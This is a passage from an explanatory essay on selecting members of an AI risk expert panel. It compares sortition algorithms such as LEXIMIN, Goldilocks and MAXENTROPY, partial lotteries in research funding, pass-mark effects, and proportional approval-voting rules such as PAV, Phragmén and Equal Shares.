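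In principle, this requires setting a probability for every feasible panel, and there are far too many of them to list. But a theorem by the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory guarantees that a small number of panels is enough. Any set of selection probabilities that the quotas allow can come from a lottery over no more panels than there are people in the pool. LEXIMIN finds suitable panels by a technique called column generation:

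1. Start with a few feasible panels and find the fairest lottery over them.
2. Give each person in the pool a weight, which is higher for people whose chances most need raising, and use an integer linear programme to find the feasible panel with the highest total weight. This is the programme that finds the panel with the highest merit score, with weights in place of scores.
3. If the new panel can make the lottery fairer, add it and go back to step 1. If it can't, the current lottery is the fairest possible.

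In the example, suppose the search starts with a single panel, made up of A1, A2, B1 and B2. Nobody from industry has any chance, so the solver might add the panel A1, B1, C1 and D1. C2 and D2 still have no chance, so it adds A2, B2, C2 and D2. The fairest lottery over these three panels never picks the all-academic one and picks each of the other two with probability 1/2, which gives everyone a chance of 1/2. With four seats for eight people, the average chance is always 1/2, so no lottery could raise the lowest chance further, and the search stops.

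On the ten real pools, LEXIMIN gave the least likely person between 26 and 65 per cent of the average chance. In the pool of 1,727, the lowest chance rose from at most 0.03 per cent to 2.6 per cent. Many people gained, because in the typical pool LEGACY had given 46 per cent of members a lower chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone. Most runs took less than a minute on a 2017 laptop, but the largest pool took 67 minutes. Organisers adopted these algorithms quickly and, according to Flanigan and Volić, drew 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025 on Panelot, a free website that the algorithms' developers run.

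A lottery over so few panels can tie people's selection together, even when everyone has the same individual chance. In the example, A1 always sits with B1, C1 and D1, so if A1 and B1 are close colleagues, the panel will include both or neither. Drawing evenly from all 16 panels with one person of each type would also give everyone a chance of 1/2, but A1 and B1 would sit together only a quarter of the time. LEXIMIN ranks the two lotteries equally, so the choice between them depends on details of the software.

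Neither lottery ever draws A1, A2, B1 and B2, the feasible panel with the highest total merit score. If each of the eight people has a 1/2 chance of being drawn, the panel has two industry members on average. The quota allows no more than two, so every panel in the lottery has exactly two.

### Goldilocks: limiting high chances too

LEXIMIN also sets no limit on high selection probabilities, so raising the lowest ones can make a few people certain to be chosen. In an example adapted from Baharav and Flanigan's *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), a pool of 2,000 has 500 Northern men, 500 Southern women, 999 Northern women and one Southern man. The panel of 20 must have exactly ten women and exactly ten Southerners.

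Any such panel has as many Northern women as Southern men. Since there is only one Southern man, the 999 Northern women can share at most one seat, and only when he is on the panel. LEXIMIN therefore puts him on every panel, which gives each Northern woman a 1 in 999 chance of being selected. MINIMAX instead makes the highest selection probability as low as possible, which leaves the Northern women with almost no chance.

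Goldilocks, which Baharav and Flanigan designed as a compromise, looks for the probabilities that minimise

highest probability ÷ average probability + average probability ÷ lowest probability,

where the average is k/n. Organisers can multiply the second fraction by a number to put more or less emphasis on low chances, but the researchers mostly leave it at 1. In the example, the three methods give these chances:

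| Method | The Southern man | Each Northern woman | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 100% | 0.100% | 1.80% |
| Goldilocks | 32% | 0.032% | 1.94% |
| MINIMAX | 2% | 0.002% | 2.00% |

The average chance is 1 per cent. Under Goldilocks, the Southern man's chance is about 32 times the average and each Northern woman's is about 1/32 of the average. The quotas and the pool rule out anything close to equal chances. The certain seat under LEXIMIN also gives people a reason to misreport their traits, which is the main reason Baharav and Flanigan wanted to limit high chances.

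They tested the methods on nine real pools, comparing each method's lowest and highest selection probabilities with the best that any method could achieve for each separately. Goldilocks came within 10 per cent of both in seven pools. In the hardest pool, LEXIMIN's highest probability was 3.5 times the lowest achievable figure. Goldilocks reduced this to 1.38 times, while its lowest probability was 70 per cent of the best possible. MINIMAX left somebody with no chance, or practically none, in eight of the nine pools.

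Quotas can make a high chance of selection unavoidable. If a quota requires one person from a group with a single candidate, any selection method must include that candidate. In a lottery with the EU's country floors, a country's only eligible applicant would be certain to be chosen. If a country had two eligible applicants, their chances would average at least 1/2.

### MAXENTROPY: drawing evenly from every feasible panel

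de Azevedo and Gölz start from the panels instead of the people. Their algorithm MAXENTROPY, from April 2026, gives every feasible panel the same probability. The name refers to entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a lottery is. Drawing evenly from the 17 feasible panels in the example has an entropy of about 4.1 bits, and tossing a coin between two panels has an entropy of 1 bit.

Organisers can describe the method as drawing the right number of people at random, checking the quotas, and starting again if any quota is broken. In the example, 17 of the 70 possible groups of four are feasible, so this takes about four attempts on average. With a real pool, it could take longer than the age of the universe, so the program uses the panel-counting method described earlier.

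Once it has the counts, the program goes through the pool one person at a time and includes each with a probability equal to the share of the remaining possible panels that contain that person. In the example, 9 of the 17 panels include A1, who therefore gets a seat with probability 9/17. If A1 is in, only 1 of those 9 panels also includes A2, who stays out with probability 8/9. Of the 8 panels left, 4 include B1, then 2 of those 4 include C1, and 1 of those 2 includes D1. The probability of drawing A1, B1, C1 and D1 is therefore

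9/17 × 8/9 × 4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/17,

and the same calculation gives 1/17 for every other feasible panel.

When there are too many quotas to count the panels that meet all of them at once, the program counts the panels that meet some of the quotas and checks the rest after drawing a panel. Without the industry quota, the example has 18 panels, the 17 feasible ones and an extra panel of C1, C2, D1 and D2. The program draws evenly from the 18 and tries again if it gets the extra panel, so the 17 feasible panels remain equally likely.

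Giving every panel an equal chance doesn't give every person an equal chance. Each academic in the example is on 9 of the 17 panels and each industry candidate is on 8, so their chances are about 53 and 47 per cent. In the pool with one Southern man, he has a 29 per cent chance under MAXENTROPY and each Northern woman has a 0.029 per cent chance. These are very close to the chances under Goldilocks, but only by coincidence. The method doesn't prevent a person's chance from being tiny if few feasible panels include them.

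MAXENTROPY gives people with identical traits the same chance of selection, both individually and in combination with others. For example, two women with the same region and employer type are equally likely to sit with any third person. When the organisers set exact quotas on a single attribute, the method is the same as stratified sampling. Column generation has neither property, because its lottery contains only a tiny share of the possible panels.

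For organisers who want LEXIMIN's or Goldilocks's selection chances without drawing from only a small set of panels, de Azevedo and Gölz offer a variant called FAIRMAXENTROPY. It gives each person a weight and makes a panel's probability proportional to the product of its members' weights. The program draws sample panels, compares people's chances with the targets, and adjusts the weights until the chances match. In the example, giving industry candidates a weight of 10 and academics a weight of 1 makes each mixed panel 100 times as likely as the all-academic one, which raises each industry candidate's chance from 47.1 to 49.97 per cent. No finite weight raises it to exactly 50, because that would require never drawing the all-academic panel.

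### How the methods compare on 86 real pools

De Azevedo and Gölz compared the algorithms on the 86 real pools mentioned earlier, which came mainly from the Sortition Foundation, MASS LBP in Canada and the newDemocracy Foundation in Australia. MAXENTROPY could handle 78 of them. For a panel of 35 from a pool of 312, it needed 70 seconds to count the panels and then about 14 milliseconds for each draw. For the pool of 1,727, it took over ten minutes to count the panels and another six minutes to draw each one, on a rented machine that used up to 50 gigabytes of memory. The eight pools it failed on all had quotas on at least eight attributes, and six of them were for panels of 82.

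The UN's rules should be much easier to handle. A program could go through the applicants by region and then by country, keeping only running totals of women, of all members, and of members from the current region and country. It could check the affiliation cap after drawing each panel, since a random panel from hundreds of institutions would seldom break it.

To compare people's chances, de Azevedo and Gölz used the 47 pools for which they had results from all the algorithms:

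| Measure | LEXIMIN | Goldilocks | MAXENTROPY | LEGACY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest selection probability, average over pools | 0.080 | 0.077 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Lowest selection probability, median pool | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Inequality of chances (Gini coefficient), average | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0.478 | 0.505 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same chance and approaches 1 as a few people take all the seats. On every measure in the table, MAXENTROPY falls between LEGACY and the two algorithms that aim for equal chances. Under MAXENTROPY, the least likely person's chance averages 3.4 per cent across the pools, but it is 0.8 per cent or less in half of them. The 47 pools exclude those where some algorithm ran out of time, so they may not represent pools with very many quotas.

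MAXENTROPY did better at mixing attributes. Quotas for women, the South and industry don't guarantee that a panel will include any Southern women from industry, so de Azevedo and Gölz counted how many distinct combinations of attributes the panels contained. On a scaled score where higher is better, the averages over 39 pools were 0.914 for MAXENTROPY, 0.908 for LEGACY, 0.830 for Goldilocks and 0.823 for LEXIMIN. MAXENTROPY also did best, and the two column generation methods worst, on two measures of how closely attributes such as education and income go together on a panel.

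These lower scores come from column generation, not from the aim of equal chances. When FAIRMAXENTROPY used LEXIMIN's probabilities as its target, the score rose from 0.823 to 0.910. De Azevedo and Gölz suspect that the panels the solver finds in step 2 are less varied than typical feasible panels. This tendency has exceptions. In the pool of eight, LEXIMIN always draws one person of each type, while MAXENTROPY occasionally draws the all-academic panel, which has only two types. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues also found that LEGACY and LEXIMIN represented combinations of a few attributes about equally well in the one pool where they checked.

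The algorithms differed most clearly when the researchers removed the quotas on one attribute, such as age, then ran them and calculated how likely the panel was to meet the missing quotas by chance. They tested 554 combinations of pool and attribute. In many of them, the probability under column generation was exactly zero, because none of the few panels it draws from met the missing quotas. Algorithms that draw from a wide range of panels did better, including FAIRMAXENTROPY with LEXIMIN's probabilities.

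For example, suppose that in the pool of eight, A1, B1, C1 and D1 are computer scientists, the other four are lawyers, and there is no quota on discipline. LEXIMIN's coin toss always produces four computer scientists or four lawyers, while MAXENTROPY produces two of each with probability 7/17, or about 41 per cent. Any list of quotas for an AI panel will leave out something that matters, such as the languages members speak or whether they have worked for a regulator, and a lottery over very few panels leaves the balance on those traits more to chance.

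The choice between these algorithms depends partly on the purpose of the lottery. The political theorist Fredrik Engelstad, quoted by Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, regarded equal chances as the strongest argument for choosing people by lot, which favours LEXIMIN or Goldilocks. De Azevedo and Gölz cite the philosophers Oliver Dowlen and Peter Stone, who value lotteries because they keep improper reasons out of the choice. That argument favours MAXENTROPY, because the quotas alone determine its probabilities and the organisers have nothing else to adjust. MAXENTROPY also makes the result as hard as possible to predict, so it is harder to know in advance whom to bribe. FAIRMAXENTROPY largely achieves both aims, but it is slow. With LEXIMIN's probabilities as the target, it produced results for only 48 of the 86 pools within the time limit, and for some of those it had not fully reached the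 target.

### Holding the lottery in public

All these algorithms run on a computer, so observers can't see whether the organisers used the probabilities they announced or reran the program until they liked the result. For a citizens' assembly in Michigan in 2020, the organisation Of By For addressed this with a physical lottery. The researchers turned LEXIMIN's lottery into a list of 1,000 feasible panels, numbered 000 to 999, in which the same panel could appear more than once. Before the draw, each person in the pool could see how many of the panels they were on. Someone on 62 of them had a 6.2 per cent chance of being selected. Lottery machines then drew the three digits of the winning panel in front of an audience.

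This method changes the probabilities slightly. A panel with a probability of 0.0137 can appear 13 or 14 times on a list of 1,000, but not 13.7. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia prove in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* that, for panels of k people and a list of m panels, the probabilities can always be rounded so that nobody's chance of selection changes by more than k/m. For a panel of 40 and a list of 1,000, this limit is four percentage points.

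The actual changes were much smaller. On 11 real pools with lists of 1,000, the best rounding method lowered the smallest selection probability by at most 0.0021, or about a fifth of a percentage point. Simpler methods lowered it by up to 0.0091. One of them, pipage rounding, exactly preserves each person's chance on average if the rounding is random, but spectators see only the resulting list.

A pool the size of the UN's would need a longer list, because the average chance of selection is about 1.5 per cent and a guarantee of four percentage points would be useless. With 100,000 panels, the guarantee improves to 0.04 points, and the organisers only have to draw two more digits. The harder part is publishing and checking the list, although a web page could show each applicant their own total.

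MAXENTROPY fits this format less well, because its lottery covers far too many panels to list. The organisers can use the program to draw, say, 10,000 panels and then pick one of them in public. Each person's overall chance of selection is the same as in a single draw, but their share of the listed panels only approximates it. With 1,000 people in the pool, de Azevedo and Gölz calculate at least a 99 per cent chance that nobody's share is off by more than 2.5 percentage points. The likely error is well below this limit for people with small chances. Someone with a 1.5 per cent chance would appear on about 150 of the 10,000 panels, give or take a dozen.

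Spectators can check that the machines give every number the same chance, but they also need to trust the list. Organisers who wanted to exclude somebody could leave them off all 1,000 panels, though that person would see a total of zero panels. If the organisers also published each coded candidate's attributes, anyone could check every panel against the quotas, but in a small field the attributes might identify people. With MAXENTROPY, the organisers could also generate several lists and publish the one they preferred. To prevent this, they could publish the program in advance and let the lottery machines draw the number that starts its random choices, so that anyone with the same data could reproduce the list.

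## Deciding whether experts should be chosen by lot

Citizens' assemblies draw lots because every citizen has an equal claim to a seat. Applicants to an AI risk panel don't have equal claims, because some know far more than others and the panel exists to use that knowledge. The panel also shouldn't be a random sample of its field because, judging by the Delphi study described earlier, such a sample would probably include no Africans.

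A weaker argument does apply here. If assessors agree that two people are both fit to serve and can't tell which would serve better, they have no good reason to prefer either and may end up choosing for a bad one. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025) lists cases where this happens, including places on medical degrees in Sweden and the Netherlands. The journalist Tim Harford describes how Egypt's Coptic Christians put the names of three favoured candidates for pope in a glass bowl, from which a blindfolded boy drew the name of Tawadros II. These cases don't involve scientific advisory bodies, though, and most of the evidence on drawing lots after expert assessment comes from research funders, who use them to choose grant proposals.

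### A pass mark, then a draw

In a lottery for an expert panel, assessors would first decide which applicants meet a standard published before the call opens. The organisers would then use one of the algorithms in the previous section to draw the panel from those who pass, within quotas for nationality, region, gender and affiliation. The quotas also have to cover fields of expertise, such as the European Commission's eight areas, because otherwise all forty people drawn could be machine learning engineers.

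Assessors can complete the first stage without giving scores. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. According to a meeting report from DORA, a campaign to reform research assessment, reviewers answer two yes-or-no questions: whether the research could be transformative, and whether it is exploratory but viable. Proposals enter the lottery if a majority of reviewers answer yes to both. The Commission's eligibility test is already close to this kind of screening.

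The organisers must also decide how high to set the quality threshold for entering the draw. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, draws lots for its small research grants among applicants who pass such a threshold. About 60 per cent do, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). At that rate, about 1,560 of the UN's 2,600 applicants would pass, and their average chance of a seat would be 2.6 per cent. If only 10 per cent passed, the average chance would be 15 per cent. But if, as before, 25 of the applicants were African, only two or three of them would pass the higher threshold, too few for any panel to meet a floor of eight, whereas about fifteen would pass the lower one.

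A German scheme for innovation in university teaching reverses the two stages. In 2024 it received 6,033 short outlines, invited 500 applicants, chosen by lot, to write full proposals, and funded 152 of them after review. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) estimate that the process took €4.2 million worth of people's time, compared with €13.1 million for ordinary review.

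A lottery would save applicants less work for an AI panel, because they submit only a form and a short CV. But the UN's reviewers had little time for each application, and a preliminary draw of 500 would have let them spend five times as long on each. It would also have left only about five of the 25 Africans, so the organisers would need quotas in that draw too, based on personal details that nobody had yet checked.

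### How well assessors can tell candidates apart

The usual argument for a lottery is that scores are too noisy to rank people near the cut-off. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, measured agreement between assessors on a scale where 1 means that they all give each proposal the same score. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.85 on four panels that scored the full range of research proposals, but 0.31 to 0.50 on five panels that scored only the middle group of applications for junior fellowships. The assessors could recognise the best and worst applications, but agreed much less about those in between.

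The paper also cites a Finnish study in which two panels assessed the same proposals. Their agreement after discussion was 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the Australian data that Barnett presents, 9 per cent of grant proposals would win funding whichever reviewers assessed them, 61 per cent would never win it, and 29 per cent would depend on the reviewers.

Noisy scores alone don't justify drawing lots. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that if a funder knows how the errors arise, some fixed choice always does at least as well on average as a lottery, because a higher score, however noisy, is more likely to belong to the better candidate. Suppose that true merit and assessors' errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points. Someone who scores one point more than a rival then has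 a 52 per cent chance of being the better candidate. The chance rises to 69 per cent with a ten-point gap and 84 per cent with a twenty-point gap. Drawing lots therefore loses almost nothing when two candidates score 71 and 70, but much more when they score 95 and 60.

Evidence from AI research also supports this conclusion. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) examined which of 10,625 rejected papers a leading machine learning conference should have accepted if it had had a few more places. Papers chosen by average score later had more citations than papers chosen by lot, for all four numbers of extra places that Wang tested. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and Wang could verify them for only about 70 per cent of the rejected papers. Still, the scores were informative even among rejected papers.

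*A Principled Approach* bases its case for lotteries on caution. Funders don't know how reviewers' errors arise, so the paper gives each proposal a range of plausible quality instead of a single score. If the ranges of two proposals overlap, either could be the better one. With one grant to award, a funder who always picks the higher score may always pick the worse proposal, while a coin toss guarantees an even chance of picking the better one. The paper's algorithm, MERIT, extends this reasoning to many grants. It also never selects a proposal while rejecting another whose range is entirely higher, which can happen in an even draw among all proposals that pass a threshold.

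On merit alone, the evidence supports drawing lots among close rivals but not among everyone who passes. The better argument for a wider draw is that it reduces the value of influence. When selectors fill forty seats by score, moving a friend from 41st place to 40th gets that friend a seat. If the organisers instead draw forty names from 260 applicants who pass, helping a friend to pass gives that friend only a 15 per cent chance of a seat on average. With a lottery, the organisers can also explain clearly why one qualified applicant got a seat and another didn't, which the UN did not do.

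### What happened when funders drew lots

More than ten research funders have used or tested lotteries, with eleven new cases since 2022, according to a Chinese report on a *Nature* article (冯, 2026, *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局*). The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses them most sparingly. A statistical model adjusts for strict and generous assessors and estimates a range of plausible ranks for each proposal. Lots may decide between proposals whose ranges include the cut-off. Each range has only a 50 per cent probability of containing the true rank. Heyard and colleagues call this narrow range a political choice that keeps the lottery groups small.

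An outside evaluation, CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), found that an average of 6 per cent of submitted proposals went into the lottery, and no more than 12 per cent in any scheme. Several panel members thought 5 to 10 per cent would be about right but believed the real figure was 25 to 33 per cent. They may have been judging by their own panels, since in one panel 29 per cent of the proposals discussed went to the lottery.

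The British Academy uses lots much more widely, and the main effect was on who applied. Applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round. Asian and Asian British researchers' share of applications rose from 13 to 19 per cent and their share of awards from 11 to 17 per cent, so most of the gain in awards came from the change in who applied. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships and attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Ken Emond, who manages the academy's research funding, told *Nature* that many scholars used to rule themselves out because they expected people from leading universities to take all the grants.

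The draw did little to correct bias at another British funder, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC, 2025), which funds its top-rated proposals directly and draws lots among the next tier. Over four rounds, applicants who were women, disabled or from ethnic minorities won less often than others, though most of the gaps were small enough to be due to chance. The gaps were about 2 percentage points for sex, 9 for ethnicity and 7 for disability, and would have been roughly 4, 12 and 8 if these applicants had not been lucky in the draw. NERC calculated that even a lottery among all fundable proposals could not have narrowed the gaps much, because assessors had already made the decisions that mattered when they rated the proposals.

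In the German scheme, women's share of awards rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to about 47 per cent in the two lottery years. But in 2022 the foundation considered proposals in the order they arrived, so the comparison doesn't show how the lottery would do against ordinary review. An AI panel with a gender quota doesn't need a lottery to balance men and women. The panel could still gain from a larger and more varied pool, especially if more people applied from groups with few candidates.

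Applicants accept lotteries, but without much enthusiasm. In the New Zealand survey, 63 per cent approved of the method. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* reports that, among respondents who knew their result, approval was 78 per cent for lottery winners and 44 per cent for people whom the panel had turned down before the draw. Only five respondents had lost in the draw, too few to show how losers feel. The British Academy's chief executive says that rejected applicants accept the outcome more readily than before (Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025)). In the German scheme, applicants were almost evenly split overall between the lottery and ordinary review, but only 35 per cent thought the lottery was fairer.

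None of this shows whether a lottery picks worse people. New Zealand's draw allowed a proper experiment, but it tested the effect of receiving the money. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years and found no clear difference in publications or citations between winners and losers, though a sample that small could easily have missed a real effect.

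### When the pass mark decides a seat

Setting a pass mark can remove a decision from the lottery without anyone noticing. For the eight invented candidates, the relaxed rules require two women, two Southerners and at most two people from industry. Without a pass mark, there are 17 feasible panels, and LEXIMIN, which makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, gives every candidate a chance of 1/2.

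A pass mark of 60 removes D2, who scored 50. Nine feasible panels remain: the all-academic one (A1, A2, B1 and B2) and eight that combine D1 with one person each of types A, B and C. C1 and C2 appear only on panels that include D1. To give each of them a chance of 1/2, LEXIMIN must never draw the all-academic panel, so D1 is on every panel it draws. The assessors' mark of 60 therefore guaranteed her a seat, although it was the lowest score of anyone who passed, and no other candidate is certain of one.

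Other algorithms soften this without removing it. D1's chance is 8 in 9 under MAXENTROPY, which draws evenly from the nine panels, and about 81 per cent under Goldilocks, which limits high chances as well as low ones. Moving the pass mark changes much more:

| Pass mark | Candidates removed | Feasible panels | D1's chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or lower | None | 17 | 50% |
| 51 to 60 | D2 | 9 | 100% |
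| 61 to 70 | D1, D2 | 1 | 0% |
| 71 or higher | B2, D1, D2 and perhaps others | 0 | No panel possible |

If one assessor's doubts had lowered D1's score to 59, the only feasible panel would have been the all-academic one. D1 would have lost a certain seat, C1 and C2 would have lost their even chances, and the four academics would have gone from even chances to certain seats. Influencing an assessor would also have the most effect in D1's case, because getting D1 past the bar guarantees a seat, while getting an ordinary applicant past it gives only a small chance of one.

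The organisers could miss the problem if they checked one quota at a time. Three women and three Southerners pass, which looks sufficient for floors of two, and the International Criminal Court's halving rule would leave both floors in place. They need to run the full lottery on the pool and look for anyone whose chance of selection is close to 1. If they find someone, the best remedy is usually to recruit another candidate. If one more woman from a Southern university passed, LEXIMIN could give everyone a chance of 1/2 again. The organisers should announce before the call opens that they will extend it in such a case, so that nobody can accuse them of extending it to reduce one person's chances.

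Real lotteries have the same sudden jump in the chance of selection at the threshold. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested MERIT and the SNSF's method on data from two AI conferences and the SNSF. They found that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 0.3. Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes the chance rise steadily with the score. It multiplies every score by the same number, adds a constant chosen so that the chances add up to the number of places, and treats results below 0 as 0 and above 1 as 1. In their example, four candidates for two places have chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

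Quotas complicate this, but the idea still works in the small pool. Suppose the organisers set no pass mark and draw one person of each type, and the two candidates' chances differ by 2 percentage points for every point between their scores. D1 then has a 60 per cent chance and D2 a 40 per cent chance. In the other types, the split is 55 to 45. If D1's score fell by one point, her chance would fall to 59 per cent. The drawback is that D2, who scored 50, would be chosen two times in five, so the assessors must be willing to call her qualified. A low bar for basic competence, with chances that rise with scores above it, seems better than a single demanding pass mark, particularly since assessors agree least about people in the middle.

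### Lost experts, bad luck and the states' say

The most obvious objection to a lottery is that it will pass over the best people. If 260 applicants qualify and the organisers draw forty with equal chances, the panel will include one or two of the ten strongest on average, and has about an 18 per cent chance of including none. Governments and many scientists would probably not accept such a panel.

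Organisers can choose some experts on merit and the rest by lot. According to Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress*, the Austrian Science Fund picks twelve projects by review and then draws twelve more by lot from the remaining good ones. In a trial by the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, a jury made its choices, and then the foundation drew the same number from all eligible applications under its legal adviser's supervision. A UN panel could fill twenty seats by score and draw the other twenty from the remaining qualified candidates, with the quotas applying to all forty.

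Another option, the "golden ticket", lets each reviewer guarantee a place for one favourite. It is meant to rescue unusual candidates, but it brings back personal discretion. Wang tested a similar rule, which favoured rejected papers that had one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. When the extra places equalled 10 per cent of the year's accepted papers, this rule did about as well as a lottery and clearly worse than choosing by average score.

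Chance can also leave gaps in a small panel. If thirteen of the 260 people who pass are specialists in, say, AI and biological weapons, a draw of forty with equal chances leaves all of them out about 11 per cent of the time. A floor for that field prevents this, but only if someone sets it in advance, and every extra floor narrows the choice and increases the likely number of candidates like D1. Selectors can use the seats filled by score to cover the gaps they foresee. Organisers should not redraw because they dislike the result, since that would bring back the discretion that the lottery was meant to remove.

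A minority of the SNSF's panel members saw the lottery as an abdication of responsibility. That seems too harsh when the lottery decides 6 per cent of cases, but the objection is stronger for a panel whose members may influence how governments treat an industry. Even with a lottery, someone is still responsible for the pass mark, the quotas and each decision to call a person qualified. If a drawn member turns out to be incompetent, the assessors who passed that person are at fault. Nobody is responsible for the choice between two qualified people, but nobody publicly explained that choice under the UN's procedure either.

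The hardest objection to answer is that states expect a say in who is chosen. The developing countries' bloc wanted governments to have more influence over which experts the UN chose, and a lottery gives them no influence over which individuals are picked once the pool is settled. Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, see a political barrier even inside research agencies, which are reluctant to admit that their reviewers can't reliably rank applications. A Secretary-General who announced a lottery would likewise be admitting to 193 governments that the UN can't reliably rank candidates.

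The General Assembly could instead vote before the draw on the standard for candidates, the quotas and the list of people who meet the standard. Governments could object to named candidates over conflicts of interest at the same stage. Ukraine could then have challenged the expert Russia nominated without abstaining on the other 39, and the Assembly would have had to judge the complaint without knowing whether that expert would get a seat. The Assembly would also have to agree in advance to appoint whoever the lottery picked. If it could reject the drawn panel and ask for another, each bloc would have a reason to keep voting no until it liked the names.

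## Selecting by votes of nominators or peers

Unlike a lottery, a vote can give governments a say in which experts are chosen. The General Assembly votes on the UN panel, but delegates can only accept or refuse a finished list. Voters could instead choose among the candidates by casting approval ballots, each naming everyone the voter finds acceptable. The voters could be states, national academies or the applicants themselves. Lackner and Skowron point out that approval ballots take much less effort than ranking all the candidates, which matters when there are thousands. Choosing a panel from these ballots is hard, especially when the panel must also meet quotas.

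### Why the most approved candidates make a poor panel

The obvious method is to give the seats to the candidates with the most approvals. Suppose twelve academies vote on the eight invented candidates for a panel of four, with no quotas for now. Seven academies approve the four Northerners, A1, A2, C1 and C2. The other five approve B1, B2 and D1. Each Northerner gets seven approvals, so the Northerners take every seat, and five academies have nobody they approved on the panel.

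The same thing could happen at the UN, where the bloc of 134 developing countries could fill the whole panel by all approving the same forty people, leaving the other 59 states with no influence on it. In the academies example, the seven should get 2.33 seats and the five 1.67, in proportion to their numbers. Computer scientists have spent the past decade working out what "in proportion" should mean when voters don't belong to parties and nobody knows in advance which of them will agree.

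### Cohesive groups and what they are owed

In this section, n is the number of voters and k is still the number of seats. Dividing n by k gives the number of voters per seat, which is three in the example. A group of voters, G, is *cohesive* for ℓ seats if it has at least ℓ × n/k voters and they all approve at least ℓ of the same candidates. Write P_i for the set of people whom voter i approves and W for the panel. The sign ∩ picks out the people in both of two sets, ∪ combines sets, and vertical bars count the people in a set. The three main requirements apply to every cohesive group:

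- *Justified representation* (JR): some voter i in G has |P_i ∩ W| ≥ 1. This applies to groups that are cohesive for one seat.
- *Proportional justified representation* (PJR): |(∪ P_i) ∩ W| ≥ ℓ, where the union covers all voters in G. The panel has at least ℓ people whom somebody in the group approves.
- *Extended justified representation* (EJR): some voter i in G has |P_i ∩ W| ≥ ℓ. At least one voter in the group approves ℓ members.

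The panel of four Northerners fails JR. A seat requires three academies, and the five academies agree on B1 but approve nobody on the panel. The panel A1, B1, B2 and D1 satisfies JR because every academy approves at least one member, but it gives three seats to the group of five academies and one to the group of seven. PJR rules this out because the seven academies are enough for two seats and agree on four candidates, so the panel must include at least two people they approve.

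JR can be weaker still. *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting* (2025) gives an example with ten voters and two seats in which electing one particular candidate is enough to satisfy JR, whoever takes the other seat.

To see how EJR goes beyond PJR, suppose six voters approve both A1 and A2. Three of them also approve B1, and the other three also approve C1. The remaining six voters approve D1 and D2. The panel B1, C1, D1 and D2 satisfies PJR, because the first six voters together approve two of its members. But each of them approves only one member, while each of the other six approves two. The panel therefore fails EJR, which requires at least one of the first six to approve two members. With the panel A1, A2, D1 and D2, every voter approves two members.

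EJR depends heavily on exact agreement. If the first six voters cross A2 off their ballots, they agree only on A1, so they are cohesive for one seat and the panel B1, C1, D1 and D2 satisfies EJR. Yet replacing B1 with A1 would give three voters a second member and leave no voter with fewer. Under EJR+, a panel fails if at least ℓ × n/k voters approve a candidate it leaves out and each of those voters approves fewer than ℓ of its members. This panel fails for ℓ = 2, because six voters approve A1 and each of them approves only one member. Any panel that satisfies EJR+ also satisfies EJR, because a group with too few members under EJR always shares a candidate whom the panel leaves out. EJR+ is also quick to check, because a computer only has to count, for each rejected candidate and each value of ℓ, the supporters who approve fewer than ℓ members. Outsiders with anonymous copies of the ballots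 could therefore check a finished panel.

All these requirements set minimums. *Beyond Lower Quota* (2026) adds a limit on over-representation. The panel A1, B1, B2 and D1 would break it, because the five academies would have three members although their share rounds up to two. Replacing D1 with A2 would leave the seven academies within their own limit.

### Three rules that satisfy them

*Proportional Approval Voting* (PAV) counts 1 for the first panel member whom a voter approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, and chooses the panel with the highest total. With the seven and five academies, giving each group two seats scores 7 × 1.5 + 5 × 1.5 = 18. Giving the larger group three of the four seats scores about 17.8, and giving it all four scores about 14.6. PAV satisfies EJR, but finding the best panel is NP-hard. Selectors can instead start with any panel and make single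 swaps that raise the total until no such swap remains, and the result still satisfies EJR.

*Sequential Phragmén*, devised by the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén in the 1890s, gives all voters imaginary money at the same steady rate. Each candidate costs one unit. As soon as a candidate's supporters have one unit between them, they buy that candidate and their balances return to zero. The seven academies buy candidates at times 1/7 and 2/7, and the five at 1/5 and 2/5, so each group again gets two seats. The method is quick to compute and satisfies PJR, but can fail EJR.

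The *Method of Equal Shares* gives every voter the same budget, k/n, which is 1/3 in the example. A candidate's supporters split the one-unit cost as evenly as their remaining money allows, and the rule selects the candidate for whom the largest individual payment is smallest. The seven academies have 2.33 units in total and buy two candidates, while the five have 1.67 and buy one. Neither group can then afford another, so the fourth seat is empty.

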